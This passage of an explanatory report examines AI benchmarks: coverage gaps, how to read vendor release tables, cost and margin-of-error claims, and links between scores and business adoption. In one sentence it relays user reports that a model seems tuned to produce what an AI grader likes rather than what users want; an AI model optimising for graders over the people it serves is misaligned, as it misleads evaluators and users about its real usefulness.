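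The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that time horizons are based on the assumption that work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. It thinks this is accurate in particular fields such as coding, but that RLI covers so many kinds of work that other factors matter more than how long the work takes people. For example, a person may be able to test a video game quickly by playing it in real time, which a current model may not be able to do at all.

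Length could still matter within each kind of work, because mixing fields can hide its effect. In an invented example, a model completes 10% of two-hour audio projects and none of the ten-hour ones, but 40% of ten-hour illustration projects and 20% of the forty-hour ones. Suppose the two-hour group is all audio, the ten-hour group is half audio and half illustration, and the forty-hour group is all illustration. The success rates for the three groups are then 10%, 20% and 20%, even though longer projects are harder in both fields.

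The RLI result is also imprecise. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 15. Splitting 15 successes into five length groups leaves an average of three in each, so a moderate decline in success on longer projects could go unnoticed. All three models show the same pattern, which makes a steep decline unlikely, though they did the same projects and may have similar strengths and weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety says the pattern may change as models improve, and it still uses the automation rate as its main measure. A coding horizon is a poor basis for predicting how long a project AI can handle in fields such as design or accounting until somebody measures horizons for those fields separately.

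### Most agent benchmarks test programming

A general factor in benchmark scores covers only the kinds of work that the benchmarks include. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds those are. They collected 43 agent benchmarks, including GDPval, SWE-bench and the public part of RLI, with 72,342 tasks in total. Because some benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, they sampled 10,288 tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to occupations and skills from O\*NET. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

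They then compared the number of examples in each field with the number of people who work in it and with the field's total pay, which they calculated by multiplying employment by median salary. Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, accounts for 7.6% of US employment but dominates the benchmarks. Three other fields have very few examples, even though people do most of the work on computers:

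| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Management is the most striking gap because the field also has some of the highest total pay. Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight skills by their importance to each job. They hardly test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

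Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how easy programming tasks are to specify and check. They acknowledge that testing programming skill heavily has value, because software can speed up work in many other fields.

Of the 43 benchmarks, GDPval covered the largest share of O\*NET's broad fields of work, at 47.8%, compared with 13.0% for SWE-bench and 39.1% for Terminal-Bench. All the benchmarks together covered only 56.5%, partly because O\*NET includes physical jobs. These figures overstate coverage, because a single task is enough to count a field as covered. The number of examples is also an imperfect measure of what developers care about, since a company may focus more on GDPval's 220 public tasks than on thousands of online shopping tasks.

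The imbalance limits what an employer can infer from the correlations. Zhu's twelve benchmarks contain very little management and almost no negotiation, so a factor that explains most of the variation in their scores might explain much less of a model's success at running a project team. Testing this would require benchmarks for that kind of work, with scores from enough models.

### Does progress in coding cause progress elsewhere?

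Scores could rise together even if getting better at coding didn't make models better at other work. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same correlations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything.

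Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second principal component, but doesn't consider it strong because the component was only borderline significant. Models that score high on this component are good at computer use and other agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

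Developers' accounts of their training also fit the view that progress in coding doesn't automatically carry over to other professional work. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's gains in professional work to better computer use and "targeted training" for professional environments. Developers also buy practice tasks in tax, law and banking. They would have little reason to do so if training on code were enough, although they might be buying the tasks to speed up gains that training on code was already producing.

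Observation is enough to test whether the scores correlate. A tester would run 20 or more models, released within a few months of one another, on both kinds of benchmark at comparable effort settings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses observed scores to give each model a single capability number, which predicts most benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues still expect that one model can be better at coding and another at interpreting images.

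Testing whether coding progress causes other progress requires an experiment. A developer could take two copies of one model, train one on coding tasks, and give the other the same amount of training on something unrelated to coding or office work. Both would then attempt the same office tasks in the same harness. If the coding copy improved by 8 points and the other by 7, nearly all of the gain would have come from extra training in general. If the figures were 8 and 1, most of the gain would have come from training on coding in particular. Only organisations that train models can run this test.

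Coding skill can directly improve agents' office work because they do much of it by writing code. A model in GDPval-AA has a command line and can build a spreadsheet or slide deck by writing a short program. RLI's newer results also come from coding agents. A model that writes better code should produce fewer corrupted files and broken formulas, whatever the subject.

Better code would fix only some failures. A better program could remove the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs, but warning Anna that she could lose her tax break depended on recognising that the deadline mattered. Testers could sort failures into these two groups to measure how much coding matters. They could also repeat the training experiment in a harness that provides ready-made spreadsheet and slide tools but doesn't let the model run its own code. If the coding copy lost its advantage there, the advantage probably came from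 writing better programs. If it kept the advantage, coding practice had probably improved broader skills, such as planning a long task or checking its own work.

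## Reading the scores in a model release

Most people first learn what a new model can do from the company that made it. The company picks the benchmarks, decides which go at the top, and often chooses the harness and effort setting. Outsiders who rerun the same tests usually get similar numbers. The bigger problems for readers are that the set of benchmarks keeps changing and that details in a footnote can change which model ranks first.

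### What comes first in each launch

| Launch | First benchmark | Coding | Other professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GDPval | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Terminal-Bench-Science | 6 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The GPT-5.2 counts cover the short table at the top of OpenAI's announcement. The GPT-6 Astra counts follow OpenAI's headings, which put three computer-use tests in a separate group. The Fable 5 row comes from CodingFleet's copy of Anthropic's table, and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

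Anthropic put coding first both times. In its written announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic also discussed software engineering before knowledge work, beginning with a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had migrated a 50-million-line codebase in a day.

OpenAI has been less consistent. It opened with office work for GPT-5.2. Its first charts for GPT-6 Astra covered scientific research tasks, unfamiliar puzzle games and mathematics, followed by Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, a test of office workflows that span several business apps. It returned to office work on 17 November with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which has the heading "A new standard for professional work" and covers documents and computer use before code. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) starts with a result from Agents'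 Last Exam, the test of multistep professional work, followed by science benchmarks and then Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 and Harvey's legal benchmark.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table also has columns for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench with 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4%, and Opus 5.5 has a higher rating than Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase, the test of messy office projects. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, even though Fable 5.2 scores higher in almost every row. Gemini 4 Carbon has no score in seven of the fourteen rows, including the Remote Labor Index (RLI), so the table is a poor guide to how it compares on freelance projects.

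Many benchmarks have also disappeared. Anthropic's June table included SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, GDPval-AA, a legal benchmark and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the November table had none of them. OpenAI's September tables had no GDPval and no version of SWE-bench. There was good reason to drop SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI had found about 30% of its public tasks broken. But the only test in all four launches, counting the appendix for GPT-5.2, is Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a set of very hard exam questions. Readers therefore can't track progress in coding or office work from December 2025 to November 2026 using these launch tables alone.

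### GDPval in OpenAI's releases

GDPval was most prominent in the GPT-5.2 launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was under growing pressure from Google and Anthropic, and that the new model did particularly well on professional tasks. OpenAI reported that the main version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 70.9% on GDPval, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, and called it the company's first model to perform at or above human expert level.

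Both percentages include ties. The appendix to OpenAI's announcement also lists clear wins, so it is possible to work out the rest:

| Result against a professional | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Tie | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Loss | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |

The headline score rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking. More than half of that increase, 17.8 points, came from ties, and the other 14.3 came from clear wins. The extra ties could mean that the model's work had become about as good as the professionals', or that graders had become more willing to call a tie. OpenAI also reports a version of the score without ties, which rose from 37.1% to 61.0%. The improvement was large by any of these measures. The claim about experts is fair for well-specified tasks because GPT-5.2 Thinking won far more often than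 it lost, although it clearly beat the professional in slightly less than half of the comparisons.

The GDPval row compares GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-5, while every other row in the short table uses GPT-5.1, which had come out less than a month before GPT-5.2. A reader who skims the table could mistake four months of progress for one. OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks, which may account for some of the gain.

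Nine months later, OpenAI left GDPval out of the GPT-6 Astra tables and didn't explain why on the launch page. The most likely reason is that the best models were winning or tying so often that the score no longer separated them well. The cost of expert graders is a less likely reason, because grading a model would cost roughly $170,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. In the GPT-6.2 launch, Agents' Last Exam took the lead position that GDPval had held in the GPT-5.2 launch.

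### Why companies feature coding or office work

Companies seldom explain why they put one benchmark above another. Four reasons seem plausible, and the evidence for them varies:

| Possible reason | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Selling to offices | OpenAI says it designed GPT-5.2 to create more economic value, and opens with the time that business users save | That this is why GDPval came first |
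| Revenue from coding | Companies that make coding tools endorse new models on the launch pages | That coding sales determine the order |
| Easy checking | Programs can score code without a human grader | That companies feature coding because it is cheap to score |
| Automating AI research | OpenAI tests its models for the ability to improve AI | That coding comes first because it matters for this research |

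The case for the office market is the strongest. Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, concluded that OpenAI was using GPT-5.2's results to make a return-on-investment case to businesses. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's pitch of Astra to businesses relies heavily on computer use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that the slow work of writing connectors between AI models and office software has held companies back. A model that can use the mouse and keyboard avoids much of that work, which helps explain why computer-use scores now appear so early.

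There is also decent evidence that AI companies care about automating their own research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on AI self-improvement next to those on biological and cybersecurity risks. According to Franzen, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark told reporters that Astra was the company's first model whose training was supervised in large part by earlier models. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning experiments. A commentator at Latent Space concluded that Astra can automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering. Still, none of this establishes why Anthropic's table lists FrontierCode first.

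Revenue is an obvious motive for featuring coding benchmarks, but the GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 launch pages give no sales figures to support it. So many coding benchmarks probably exist because code is easy to check. That explains less about which benchmarks companies feature, since Anthropic also reports RLI, which people grade by hand.

### The Agents' Last Exam claim

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also says Fable's leaderboard result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what the points measure, which harness and effort setting each model used, what happened to the excluded tasks, and the margin of error.

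#### Points and harnesses

Agents' Last Exam has two scores, a pass rate and a mean score that gives partial credit. In June, The Executive Brief listed Fable 5's pass rate as 22.0% and its mean score as 40.5%. OpenAI's September table lists the same model at 48.7%, so OpenAI is probably reporting the mean score. If so, the 5.5-point difference doesn't mean that Astra finished an additional 5.5% of the tasks.

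GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in the same table. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher, so if the September figure still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 about 59.0%.

The harness could account for much of this gap. In June, GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 42.8% in OpenAI's Codex and 45.8% in another harness, Ale Claw. That 3-point difference is more than half of Astra's lead. Codex had the higher pass rate, though, so the ranking of the two harnesses depends on the measure.

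#### The nine missing tasks

Fable 5.2 has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When they flag a request, a weaker model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. The nine tasks therefore probably involved biology or cybersecurity.

Let N be the number of tasks in the exam, F Fable's average on the tasks that counted, and f its average on the nine that didn't. Its score on the whole exam would be

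((N − 9)F + 9f) / N

Suppose the exam has 150 tasks, an invented number. With F at 59.0%, Fable's full score would be 55.5% if it scored zero on the nine missing tasks and 61.5% if it scored perfectly on them. Astra's lead would be between 3 and 9 points. Nine perfect scores could cancel that lead only if the exam had 67 tasks or fewer, which is unlikely for a test that spans 55 fields of work. So Astra would probably still be ahead if the missing tasks were counted, though the size of its lead could change.

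As with refusals on GDPx, a buyer should count the answers it will get, including the fallback model's. Someone comparing the two models' abilities should leave out the nine tasks for both. In its September tables, OpenAI left Fable out of three life-science tests because it refused most of the questions, used Mythos, a less restricted version of Fable, in two others, and used Opus 5's answers on a health benchmark when Fable 5.1 refused.

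This has been a problem for independent testers too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't easily tell which model had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

#### Where a twentyfold cost gap could come from

The two models have the same list price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable is cheaper for cached input (text the model has already processed), at $0.20 per million tokens against $0.40. These prices can't explain a twentyfold difference in cost, so Fable must have processed far more text.

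Earlier comparisons found smaller gaps. In June, BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that Agents' Last Exam cost $15.70 per task with Fable 5 and $3.80 with GPT-5.5, a ratio of about four. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on its own tests that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort and Fable 5.1 used 78,000, a ratio of about three.

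GPT-6.2 Astra may be much more efficient. OpenAI might also have run it at a lower effort setting than Fable, which would be legitimate as long as the 5.5 points and the 5% cost figure come from the same run. Combining the best score from one setting with the cost from another would be misleading.

Even if the ratio is accurate, an employer who pays someone to review the work would save much less than 95%. Suppose Fable costs $15.70 per task, as its predecessor did in June, and Astra costs 5% of that, or $0.79. If a professional reviews the work for $86, as on GDPval, switching to Astra cuts the total from $101.70 to $86.79, a saving of about 15%. The saving would be 95% only for work that nobody checks.

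#### Could the lead be chance?

Newsroom America reports OpenAI's claim without a margin of error. The margin depends on how much the difference between Astra's and Fable's scores varies from task to task. If that difference has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is a guess, the margin of error for the average difference over N tasks is 1.96 × 40/√N, or 7.8 points for 100 tasks and 3.9 points for 400. Under this assumption, a 5.5-point lead would be statistically significant only if the exam had more than about 200 tasks.

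The cost advantage is therefore more convincing than the lead in quality. Even if OpenAI's figure were too low by a factor of three, Astra would still cost 15% as much. Artificial Analysis also found that OpenAI's models offer most of the best combinations of score and cost on its broad index, although Fable 5.2 has the highest score.

### Company figures and independent runs

When companies and outside testers run the same benchmark, the results are usually close, though not always close enough to settle a ranking. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a good example. The second column comes from OpenAI's launch page and the third from Snorkel AI's results:

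| Model | OpenAI | Snorkel AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 53.9% |

OpenAI reports a slightly lower score for its own model than Snorkel AI does, so there is no sign here that OpenAI inflated it. But Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.3, effectively a tie.

Readers can also check launch pages from different companies against one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both give GPT-6 Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reported 68.1%. The difference matters because OpenAI later said that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a record by scoring 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. That would put GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.6% using OpenAI's original figure, just below Fable 5.2's 74.6%, or at 77.1% using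 Anthropic's, which would be a record. Artificial Analysis ranks OpenAI first on this test, so the record claim is probably right and the 64.6% figure out of date.

The table of scores in a model release may have blank cells for a strong competitor. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model", but its table has no results for Fable 5.1 on any of the three computer-use tests, probably because Fable 5.1 was very new at the time. Anthropic later reported scores of 83.5% for Fable 5.1 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of one of these tests. Readers have to trust Anthropic on that comparison, but it casts doubt on OpenAI's claim.

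In a similarly bold heading for coding, OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but its own table shows more mixed results. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, on another public benchmark and on an internal test, while Fable 5 leads on both versions of FrontierCode and Opus 5 leads on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unrelated changes and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it didn't optimise these instructions for the test, but they match what FrontierCode's graders look for.

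The September scores are also the highest that each model achieved at any effort setting, which tends to inflate them a little. If three settings are equally good and each result has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the three will be about 1.7 points too high on average. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, ARC Prize tested Astra in the harness that preserves its reasoning and measured 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. OpenAI's table shows the 99.9%. A difference in harnesses would matter much more. The same row lists Opus 5 at 30.2%, and if that score came from the minimal harness, the fairer comparison is with the 62.7% that Astra scored there at maximum effort.

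Two tests can also use the same word for different measures. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92% to 51% for the same models. Its rates are higher because they measure how often a model guesses, counting only questions it can't answer correctly. Both tests showed a large improvement, but the Artificial Analysis rate rose again to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

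Even when an outside tester produces the results, the company releasing the model decides which ones to feature. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on a science index from Vals AI. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in financial analysis on Vals AI's leaderboards in autumn 2026, and a bank should give that ranking more weight than the science index.

Users may also dislike a model that tests well. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected user reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and found that they were mostly negative. Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company has more work to do to make the models nice to work with. These reports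 don't come from a random sample of users, but they are a reason to be cautious about scores from automated graders.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

Many launch reports quote the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Until the end of 2025, the index relied heavily on exams and contests. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU; and AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students. It added GDPval-AA and other tests on which models had more room to improve. The index kept its name, but its score has since depended partly on how well a model prepares documents and spreadsheets, which GDPval-AA tests.

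Artificial Analysis has since replaced GDPval-AA as well. Version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Benchmarks and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

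GDP.pdf, from Surge AI, tests models with questions about long professional documents. CritPt covers physics, AA-Omniscience covers factual knowledge and guessing, and HLE-Diamond is a selection from Humanity's Last Exam. Five of the nine benchmarks, which make up 60% of the total weight, require the model to carry out a task with tools instead of answering a question.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, so Artificial Analysis has to convert it before adding it to the percentages. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1785 becomes 0.64, which contributes 9.6 points to the index. A 100-point lead on AA-Briefcase adds only 0.75 points to the index.

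A large advantage in office work can almost disappear in a combined index score. In Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 231 points on AA-Briefcase, which would add 1.7 points to its index score. Astra leads by 9.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which would offset 1.4 of those points. An accounting firm has no use for the science result, so it should look at the knowledge-work scores separately.

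Scores from different versions also can't be compared directly. In September, OpenAI reported 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1. In November, Artificial Analysis put the same model at about 57 on version 5 and said that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 5 points, for a score of about 62. A reader who compared 61.2 with 62 would think that the new model had barely improved.

### How to read a release table

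1. Find the rows closest to the work you need done. Ignore the overall index unless you need a bit of everything.
2. Compare the table with the company's previous one. If a benchmark has disappeared, check whether its builders or an outside tester found it faulty or saturated. If neither did, look for a current score elsewhere.
3. Read the footnotes to those rows, looking for different harnesses, extra instructions, excluded tasks and fallback models. A blank cell means that the comparison is missing, so don't treat it as a win for the company.
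4. Check the units. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2's score on banking spreadsheets was 9.3% higher than GPT-5.1's, but the rise from 59.1% to 68.4% is 9.3 percentage points, or about 16%. The Decoder described Fable 5's GDPval-AA rating of 1932 as 2.2% above Opus 4.8's 1890. Only the gap matters on an Elo scale, and a 42-point lead means that Fable 5 should win about 56% of their comparisons.
5. Compare the gap with the margin of error. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5.1 at 1853 on GDPval-AA and Opus 5 at 1824, with overlapping margins, so the choice between them should have depended on something else, such as price.
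6. Look for the same result in a competitor's table or an independent run. If the order changes, treat the models as tied.
7. Add the cost of checking the work to the cost of running the model. If two models are still close, give both of them a dozen recent jobs and have the person who normally reviews such work grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

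## Whether scores predict what firms do with AI

The little direct evidence available shows at best a weak link between benchmark scores and business use of AI. A firm's circumstances seem to matter more, because firms with access to the same models use them to very different degrees. Governments and investors may still have to rely on scores to guess what thousands of firms will do, because they can't test models on each firm's recent work as an employer can.

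### Four meanings of adoption

The loosest meaning of "adoption" is access. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company's products reach 2.5 million businesses. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau measure something similar when they ask firms whether they use AI. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as one where agents do the bookkeeping.

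Frequency of use is more informative. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the volume of ChatGPT messages from business customers grew eightfold in a year. But that volume includes messages people send again because the earlier answers were useless.

Adoption can also mean that people delegate whole tasks to AI instead of asking it for advice. It can also mean that a firm gets more done, or does the same work in less time. A score could predict one kind of adoption without predicting the others. GDPval comes closest to measuring whether a model could do delegated work, while most of the available data on firms measure whether people have access to AI or how often they use it.

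### OpenAI's study of 19 departments

The most direct test of a knowledge-work benchmark is OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar. They studied users of ChatGPT's two business plans around the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests per active user grew 3.5-fold for OpenAI's large reasoning models and 1.4-fold for all models between 20 April and 22 November, so the large models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

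Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 departments, such as engineering, sales and administration. The share of use going to these models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval (correlation 0.34).

Squaring that correlation gives 0.12, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. Predicting each department's growth from the GDPval gains would produce errors only about 6% smaller than predicting the average for every department.

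With 19 departments, the correlation itself is also very uncertain. A simple way to get a 95% interval is to convert r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With 19 departments, the correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.69, using Fisher's z-transformation. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish a link, but it doesn't rule out quite a strong one either. The same correlation would have needed about 34 departments for the interval to exclude zero.

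The correlation of 0.34 may understate the link, because GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation. Luck could easily move a model's measured gain in one occupation by several points, and random errors like this weaken a correlation. If half of the variation in the measured gains were noise, the correlation with the true gains would be about 0.48 (0.34/√0.5).

Other features of the study make its result less useful, whatever the true correlation is. OpenAI studied only its own customers, so a law firm that moved to Claude because Claude was better at contracts would not count as evidence that scores matter. Measuring proportional growth also favours departments that started low, since a rise from 2% to 4% counts as 100% growth and a rise from 40% to 60% counts as 50%. The study also counts requests rather than finished work. Mokski and Sarkar rightly claim only that benchmarks may be useful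 for forecasting use but don't account for everything that influences it.

### Scores and the choice of model

The highest-scoring model is not always the one people use most. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to about 400 models, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated analysis from November, compared 30 days of this traffic with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 26 models. The highest-scoring model ranked fifth in use, and the most used model scored below the median.

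On average, a model that scored 10 points higher on the index had about 14% less traffic, but the uncertainty interval ran from 50% less to 49% more, so the analysis can't rule out a moderate link in either direction. It also included only models among OpenRouter's 50 most used. Leaving out weak models that get little use hides part of any link between scores and traffic.

EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports 20% more traffic for every 10-point rise in model intelligence, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. The article gives no method, and the two estimates may measure different things. Still, the interval from OpenRouter would include a 20% effect but not a 69% one.

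Developers on OpenRouter mostly choose cheap models. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that about 80% of the traffic went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models costing $5 or more. The title refers to management scholar Clayton Christensen's idea that a market leader can end up supplying more performance than most customers will pay for.

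Counting tokens understates the importance of expensive models. If the cheap models cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, the middle group $2.50 and the expensive ones $8, the expensive models would account for about 24% of spending on input but only 3.3% of the volume. Such traffic is compatible with Kan and colleagues' expectation that AI revenue will come from a few very demanding kinds of work. OpenRouter is also a poor sample of large firms, many of which buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

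### Who hands work to agents

The best data on delegated work come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex. Codex began as a coding agent, but people also use it to write documents and analyse data. Its weekly active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

Users also gave Codex longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, the share was 25.6%. These figures are rough because an AI classifier estimated the task times, and the tasks came from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data.

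Despite the growth, only 17.3% of active business users in June had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users and almost everyone at OpenAI. Engineers used it far more than other staff. For the average engineer with a business account, Codex produced 26.8% of the text from OpenAI's tools and ChatGPT produced the rest. Codex's share was 15.2% for data and analytics staff and 1.9% for legal staff.

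A few heavy users did most of the delegating. When Johnston and colleagues pooled all the output, Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' total and 17.6% of the legal staff's. The legal figure is nine times the average across individual users, so how much lawyers appear to use agents depends heavily on the method.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes the same period as a boom in the use of AI for office work. Between February and June, the number of business users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, but only fivefold in engineering. The legal multiple is so large mainly because few lawyers used Codex in February. The average engineer's Codex share had quintupled since January, a gain of about 21 percentage points. The average legal user's share had reached only 1.9%, so it can't have risen by more than 1.9 points.

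The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Evidence of programmers' early lead in using AI also comes from outside OpenAI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls software one of the earliest and most prominent areas of AI adoption, citing a 2025 paper from Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve.

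### Do coding or knowledge-work scores fit better?

Coding benchmarks fit the order in which occupations adopted agents better than knowledge-work benchmarks do. Engineers adopted them first, then data analysts, and lawyers much later. Coding scores also help explain some use outside engineering. Coding and operating computer systems account for nearly 75% of the messages that business users send to agents, and in design departments coding alone accounts for almost 60%. A design firm choosing an agent might therefore find FrontierCode scores useful, even though the benchmark tests coding.

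Knowledge-work scores fit the more recent growth in AI use better. Use outside engineering took off in 2026, when scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) rose from about 4% to 41%. OpenAI attributes some of this growth to its efforts to improve on evaluations such as GDPval. But two things that rise in the same year will look related whether or not they are. Mokski and Sarkar avoided this problem by comparing departments, and found only a weak correlation.

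The good fit of coding scores may also have a different cause. OpenAI says software came first because codebases give agents clear context and tests make the results easy to verify. The same qualities make code easy to benchmark, so they could explain both why coding scores rose early and why programmers delegated early, even if the scores influenced no one.

Neither kind of score can explain differences between people who use the same model. In January 2026, OpenAI's own legal staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. In June, Codex's share for the average legal user at OpenAI's customers was 1.9%. Those customers all had access to the same models, but the top 10% of firms generated 2.6 times as much output per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as much by June.

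A score for an occupation measures performance on its central tasks, but people often use AI for other tasks. In an earlier edition of OpenAI's business data, only a tenth of messages from finance staff involved analysis or calculation. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. If a marketer builds a dashboard with AI, that use appears under marketing, although the relevant skill is programming.

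Matching scores to activities instead of departments would avoid this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 work activities in October. With 165 activities, a correlation of 0.34 would have an interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.47, which excludes zero. However, the data cover consumer accounts, and firms might behave differently. The comparison would also require sorting benchmark tasks into the same categories first.

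### Trials with software developers

Usage data don't show how much people benefit from using AI. In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In August 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was already about 75%.

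*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that started in August 2025. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
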